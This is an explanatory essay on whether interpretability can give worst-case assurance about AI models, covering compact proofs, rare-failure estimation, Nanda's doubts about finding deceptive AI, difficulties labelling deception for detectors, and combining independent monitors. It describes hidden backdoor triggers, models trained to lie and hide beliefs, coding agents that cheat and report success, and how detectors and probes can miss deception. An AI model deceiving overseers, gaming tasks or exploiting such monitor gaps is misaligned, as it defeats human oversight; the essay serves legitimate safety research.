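Sampling is limited because it tests the model one input at a time. Someone who understood the mechanism might be able to reason about all inputs at once. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to use this kind of understanding to prove how accurate a very small transformer is. Transformers are the type of network that language models use. This one reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to check every one and compare the proofs with the model's actual accuracy. The team trained 151 such models from different random starting points, and the models were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average.

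Each model has one attention head, which attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the number one below it. The head then copies whichever number it attends to most. If the largest number is 40 and the next largest is 38, the head attends nearly 12 times as strongly to 40, and the model outputs 40.

To turn this explanation into a proof, the team wrote programs that calculate a lower bound on the model's accuracy from its weights, and proved that the bound holds. Where the explanation doesn't cover something, the program uses the worst possible case. A proof is short, or compact, if its program needs little calculation.

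| How the proof works | Calculations (approximate) | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Checks only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treats much smaller numbers as a group | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Same, but takes the worst case of each part separately | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Replaces two of the model's matrices with simpler ones and bounds the error crudely | 4 million | 0.0003% |

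The saving in the second row comes from the model's structure. For the sequence 5, 12, 40, 9, for example, Gross and colleagues prove that the model must be right if it is right on the simpler sequences that mix 40 and 9 with only 5 or only 12. This cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers proven accuracy by less than five points. The next saving, a factor of 16, lowers it by another 25 points.

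The fourth row shows how easily a proven bound can fall far below the true value. Suppose two parts of a model contribute 0 and 10 to the right answer's score on some inputs, and 10 and 0 on the others. The total is always 10, but a proof that takes the minimum of each part separately can guarantee only 0, because it allows for both parts contributing 0 at once, which never happens. When the team accounted for what the parts had in common, the accuracy they could prove doubled with about the same amount of computation.

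Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the model. Among proofs of the same type, bounds tended to be tighter when the explanation described the model more faithfully. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations from any source for accuracy and simplicity. This test is stricter than MIB's faithfulness scores, which apply to chosen inputs. Leaving out awkward cases doesn't improve an explanation's grade, because those cases count as failures in the proof.

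Even so, the proven figure is an average. A proof that the model is right at least 95.3 per cent of the time allows up to about 790,000 wrong answers, when the real number is about 13,000. Even a bound of 99.99999 per cent would allow one wrong answer, which is enough for a hidden trigger to exist. Someone who only wanted the average could test 10,000 random inputs and typically conclude that accuracy was above 99.8 per cent, a much stronger claim than the proof's, though held with 95 per cent confidence rather than certainty.

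### Errors that might add up

Gross and colleagues identify the part of the model they can't explain as the main obstacle to going further. In their explanation, one large pattern determines attention, and they treat everything else as noise. The noise is small, but they have no short argument that it stays small when the model multiplies its matrices together.

Suppose the noise is the sum of 100 terms, each either 0.1 or -0.1. If the signs are effectively random, the terms mostly cancel and the total is usually around 1 in size. If the signs are all the same, it is 10. When the right answer leads by 5, the model will almost never make a mistake, but a proof has to cover the worst case, so it can't rule out a mistake. With four times as many terms, the typical total doubles while the worst case quadruples. In the experiments, simplifying each matrix separately gave a worst-case error orders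 of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the resulting bound useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel, in which case better interpretability wouldn't remove the problem.

Their model also had only one layer and no MLP blocks, and the team acknowledges that the proofs gave no new insight into it. A language model has many layers of attention and MLP blocks, and nobody can write "does not deceive its users" as a formula that a program could check.

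One way round this is to let another AI system define failure. The Alignment Research Center, an alignment theory group that funded the compact proofs, describes a hypothetical "catastrophe detector" in *Competing with sampling*. The detector is built from several language models that investigate each output, and the property to guarantee is that it never fires. This property is precise, but the guarantee would cover only the catastrophes that the detector recognises.

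*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural-network verification tools to find circuits that provably match the whole model across a continuous region of inputs, and tests them on vision models. This improves on checking separate examples, but it guarantees only that the circuit agrees with the model in that region. Both could still misbehave there in the same way.

Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks trained on simple puzzles, best shows how far these results are from a chatbot. One network, with 10 parameters, picks the smaller of two numbers. The researchers calculated from its weights alone that it should be wrong about once in 13,000 tries, very close to the measured rate. They more or less understand a network with 32 parameters, but have not managed to understand one with 432, which picks the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent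 accuracy.

The researchers made some progress on the larger network. Five of its 16 neurons track running maximums, some of which leave out one recent number. This is useful because leaving out the largest number turns the maximum into the second-largest. Most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, and the researchers have not dealt with the errors in their approximations. They would consider it a major breakthrough if a method that estimates this network's accuracy from its weights could match random sampling using the same amount of computation.

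### Estimating failures nobody has seen

A reliable estimate of how often a model fails would be useful even without a proof, as long as it worked for failures too rare to sample. Wu and Hilton test such estimates on small transformers. They specify exactly how the inputs are generated, choose a token that the model almost never produces, and estimate the probability that the model ranks it first. The true probabilities in these tests range from about one in 100,000 to one in a billion, and establishing them takes a great deal of computing.

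One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrects for how much the search over-represents them. Suppose a trigger phrase appears in one text in ten million, and a researcher generates texts so that it appears in half of them, making texts with the phrase five million times too common. If 40 per cent of her texts contain the phrase and produce the rare output, and no others do, her estimate is 0.4 divided by five million, or 8 in 100 million. This works well if the search finds the phrase. If it doesn't, the estimate is zero, and underestimating the risk is the most dangerous error in a safety test.

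The alternative to searching for inputs is to extrapolate from activations. The researcher splits each recorded activation into the part that favours the target token and the rest, then combines every first part with every second part. Ten thousand activations give 100 million combinations, some of which may produce the token even if none of the originals did. The method tends to overestimate the probability of rare events because it assumes that the two parts vary independently, and they often don't. Wu and Hilton found that both approaches beat plain sampling and that searching for inputs did better.

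*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) also works with activations but approaches the rare event in stages. A one-in-a-million event can be split into six stages, each reached by one in ten of the activations that reached the previous stage. At each stage, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the token, copies them, and varies the copies while keeping them similar to ordinary activations. This similarity depends on a distribution fitted to recorded activations, so some copies may be states that no real text would produce.

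When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, this method did better than recombining activations on the one-layer and four-layer models, and about equally well on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombination could do better because it tends to guess too high. Parulekar and Liu therefore recommend choosing the method according to how much harm each kind of error would do. For a catastrophe, an estimate that is ten times too high is usually less harmful than one that is ten times too low, though a company that always assumed the worst might never release anything.

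The most impressive result so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), which follows an approximate probability distribution through the layers of a simple network using only its weights, without running the network. According to Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, this method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. Its advantage was greatest for rare events. With the computation needed for a million samples, it could sometimes estimate a probability of one in 100 million to within 30 per cent.

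But these networks had random weights, and training creates the kind of structure that the approximation leaves out. AIcrowd, which runs a contest on the problem with the Alignment Research Center, calls white-box estimation for trained networks "remarkably hard" and notes that existing methods break down in deeper networks. The approach also may not be interpretability in Marks's sense, since it doesn't require a person to understand anything. The Center calls its work ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps not interpretability.

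### Nanda's case against high reliability

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, written after Amodei's essay, Nanda (2025) says he doesn't expect any current line of research to produce highly reliable checks on systems much smarter than people. He roughly defines "highly reliable" as a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He says he used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic route to such reliability.

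Finding a mechanism for deception would be evidence that a model is deceptive, but failing to find one might only mean that the researcher missed it. Nanda asks how much of a model someone would have to understand before finding no deception would be reassuring, and whether even 99.99 per cent would be enough. People who trust interpretability over behavioural tests argue that a deceptive model can say whatever its developers want to hear, but that faking its internal processes seems much harder. Nanda thinks they apply a double standard, because they see the flaws in behavioural tests but overlook equally serious ones in interpretability, which exist even when a model isn't trying to hide anything.

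One reader of *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* proposed running only the part of the model that people understand, which would remove any deception hidden in the last 0.1 per cent that they don't. One reply pointed out that existing explanations cover perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of the tiny parts of models they describe. Another warned that an SAE's reconstruction can carry information its labels don't mention, for example in the exact strength of each latent, so running the reconstruction wouldn't remove everything that people fail to understand. The proposal is sound in principle, but it needs the kind of explanation that Gao's team is still trying to produce.

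Nanda's claim is a forecast, and he says he isn't very confident in it. He makes an exception for AI systems that might one day do thousands of years' worth of interpretability research, which he doesn't feel able to reason about.

### When is a false statement a lie?

A developer can't know how good a deception detector is without some examples known to be deceptive and others known to be honest. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't yet have such examples. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a model tries to give somebody a false belief to achieve something. To label a transcript as strategic deception, a researcher has to know what the model believed and wanted, and the transcript alone may not show this.

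A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be trying to mislead Alice, or it may be executing a reflex that doesn't depend on what Alice believes. Similarly, a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out and plays, may be trying to fool its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If the model's behaviour is only a reflex, a detector of strategic deception should perhaps not flag it.

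Role-play causes similar trouble. In one example from MASK, an honesty benchmark that xAI uses in its risk management framework, the model plays a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and steady gaze. When Smith and colleagues asked it what job the author of such a prompt probably had, it very often guessed an AI safety or machine-learning researcher. It seems to have been writing fiction, in which case its character's lie doesn't show that the model was being dishonest.

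In other cases, a prompt may change what the model believes. When the team told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under questioning and was hard to talk out of it. With the MASK prompts, by contrast, telling Gemini to stop role-playing was almost always enough to make it drop the false claim. If Gemini believed it was Qwen, its false statement was an honest mistake.

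Doubts about labels matter a great deal at the low error rates a monitor needs. Suppose researchers test a detector on 30,000 transcripts labelled honest, but 300 of them (1 per cent) are actually deceptive. A detector that catches 95 per cent of deceptive transcripts and never flags an honest one would flag 285 of these. The researchers would count them all as false alarms and calculate a false-alarm rate of nearly 1 per cent, when the true rate is zero.

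Researchers can avoid some of this by using cases in which a model writes down its plan to deceive, but the detector may then learn to recognise written plans and fail on a model that doesn't write its plan down. If researchers instead train a model to lie and to hide it, as in the auditing games, then the better the model hides a belief, the less evidence there is that it has the belief at all. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about models that act as well as talk, such as coding agents that cheat on a task and report success, because a model's actions can contradict its statements.

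These problems affect any detector, including one that asks the model whether it lied. Detectors that read activations also need deception to leave a common trace inside the model, and it may not. A chess program can use the same tactical trick repeatedly without representing it internally, because its search finds each move separately. A model might likewise deceive people often without a "deception" direction that a probe could find.

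A probe trained on simple lies might work perfectly well on strategic ones, and Smith and colleagues don't claim that detectors will fail, but nobody could show that the probe worked. Without that evidence, a company is unlikely to halt a release because the probe raised an alarm.

### Two imperfect methods

Nanda still wants interpretability in what he calls a portfolio of defences, because it may add a "de-correlated signal", meaning that its errors differ from those of behavioural tests. His portfolio would also include tricks such as asking the same question of many copies of a model that can't coordinate their answers.

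Suppose behavioural tests miss 10 per cent of bad models and an interpretability method misses 30 per cent. If their misses are independent, both methods miss only 3 per cent. If the interpretability method misses every model that the behavioural tests miss, the figure stays at 10 per cent and the extra work achieves nothing. In general, the share that both miss is

ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)),

where a and b are the two miss rates and r is the correlation between misses. With r at 0.3, it is about 7 per cent, so even a modest correlation destroys more than half of the benefit.

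Independent false alarms would help even more. A monitor could combine two detectors as good as the one in the monitoring example and raise the alarm only when both fire. If their errors are independent, they catch 90 of the 100 bad episodes in a million, five fewer than one detector alone, but flag about 100 harmless ones instead of 9,999. A reviewer could read all of those in two days.

To measure whether behavioural tests and interpretability miss flaws independently, researchers could collect many models with planted flaws and many harmless ones, and have a separate team for each method audit every model blind. They could then compare the interpretability team's catch rate on the flawed models that the behavioural team missed with its catch rate on all the flawed models. If the two rates are about the same, the misses are roughly independent. The same comparison on the harmless models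 would show whether false alarms are independent.

This would take many models. If behavioural tests miss a tenth of flawed models, 300 of them provide only 30 misses, and a catch rate of 70 per cent on those 30 would be uncertain by about 16 points either way. The flaws should also differ from one another, since 30 copies of one flaw amount to little more than one test.

AuditBench's results are discouraging, although it wasn't designed to measure independence. White-box tools helped mainly with the models that chat alone already caught fairly often, and made no difference or made things worse on the hardest ones. That looks more like shared weaknesses than independent errors, but the same AI agent used all the tools, so some of the shared weakness may come from the agent.

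There is also reason to expect more independence in real models than in experimental ones. One reader of Nanda's post pointed out that companies work hard to make commercial models sound friendly, which may make the models' words a poor guide to their aims while affecting their internals less. This advantage could disappear if developers also began training models to satisfy the interpretability tools.

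Using independent methods can't entirely replace testing. If three methods each missed 10 per cent of bad models and their misses were fully independent, all three would miss only one bad model in 1,000, which matches Nanda's 99.9 per cent. To confirm that figure directly, researchers would need to test about 3,000 bad models and find that at least one method caught each of them. With fewer, they would be relying on the assumption of independence, which a capable deceptive model would have a strong incentive to break.

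### Benchmarks or methods?

Worst-case assurance is lacking partly because benchmarks measure average performance, mostly on failures that are common enough to count. For strategic deception, benchmarks may also lack the right labels, so a good detector could exist without anyone being able to prove that it works.

But the methods also fall short on tests that measure the right thing. In a compact proof, only behaviour that researchers can explain counts towards the guarantee, as assurance requires. Yet for a one-layer model that picks the largest of four numbers, the shortest proofs guarantee at most about 70 per cent accuracy, although the model is almost always right. Researchers can't yet match random sampling on a trained network with 432 parameters. Better benchmarks would make these weaknesses easier to see but wouldn't fix them.

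Behavioural testing doesn't provide this assurance either, so interpretability's failure to provide it is no reason to prefer prompts and probes. But that failure does weaken the defence that interpretability's poor benchmark scores don't matter because its real purpose is assurance. Interpretability might still reduce the risk of missing a failure, and the experiment on independent errors would show by how much, at least for planted flaws. If a company's travel assistant passes 10,000 tests and an investigator finds nothing suspicious in its latents, they have good grounds to think that failures are rare in ordinary use, but they can't conclude that there are none.
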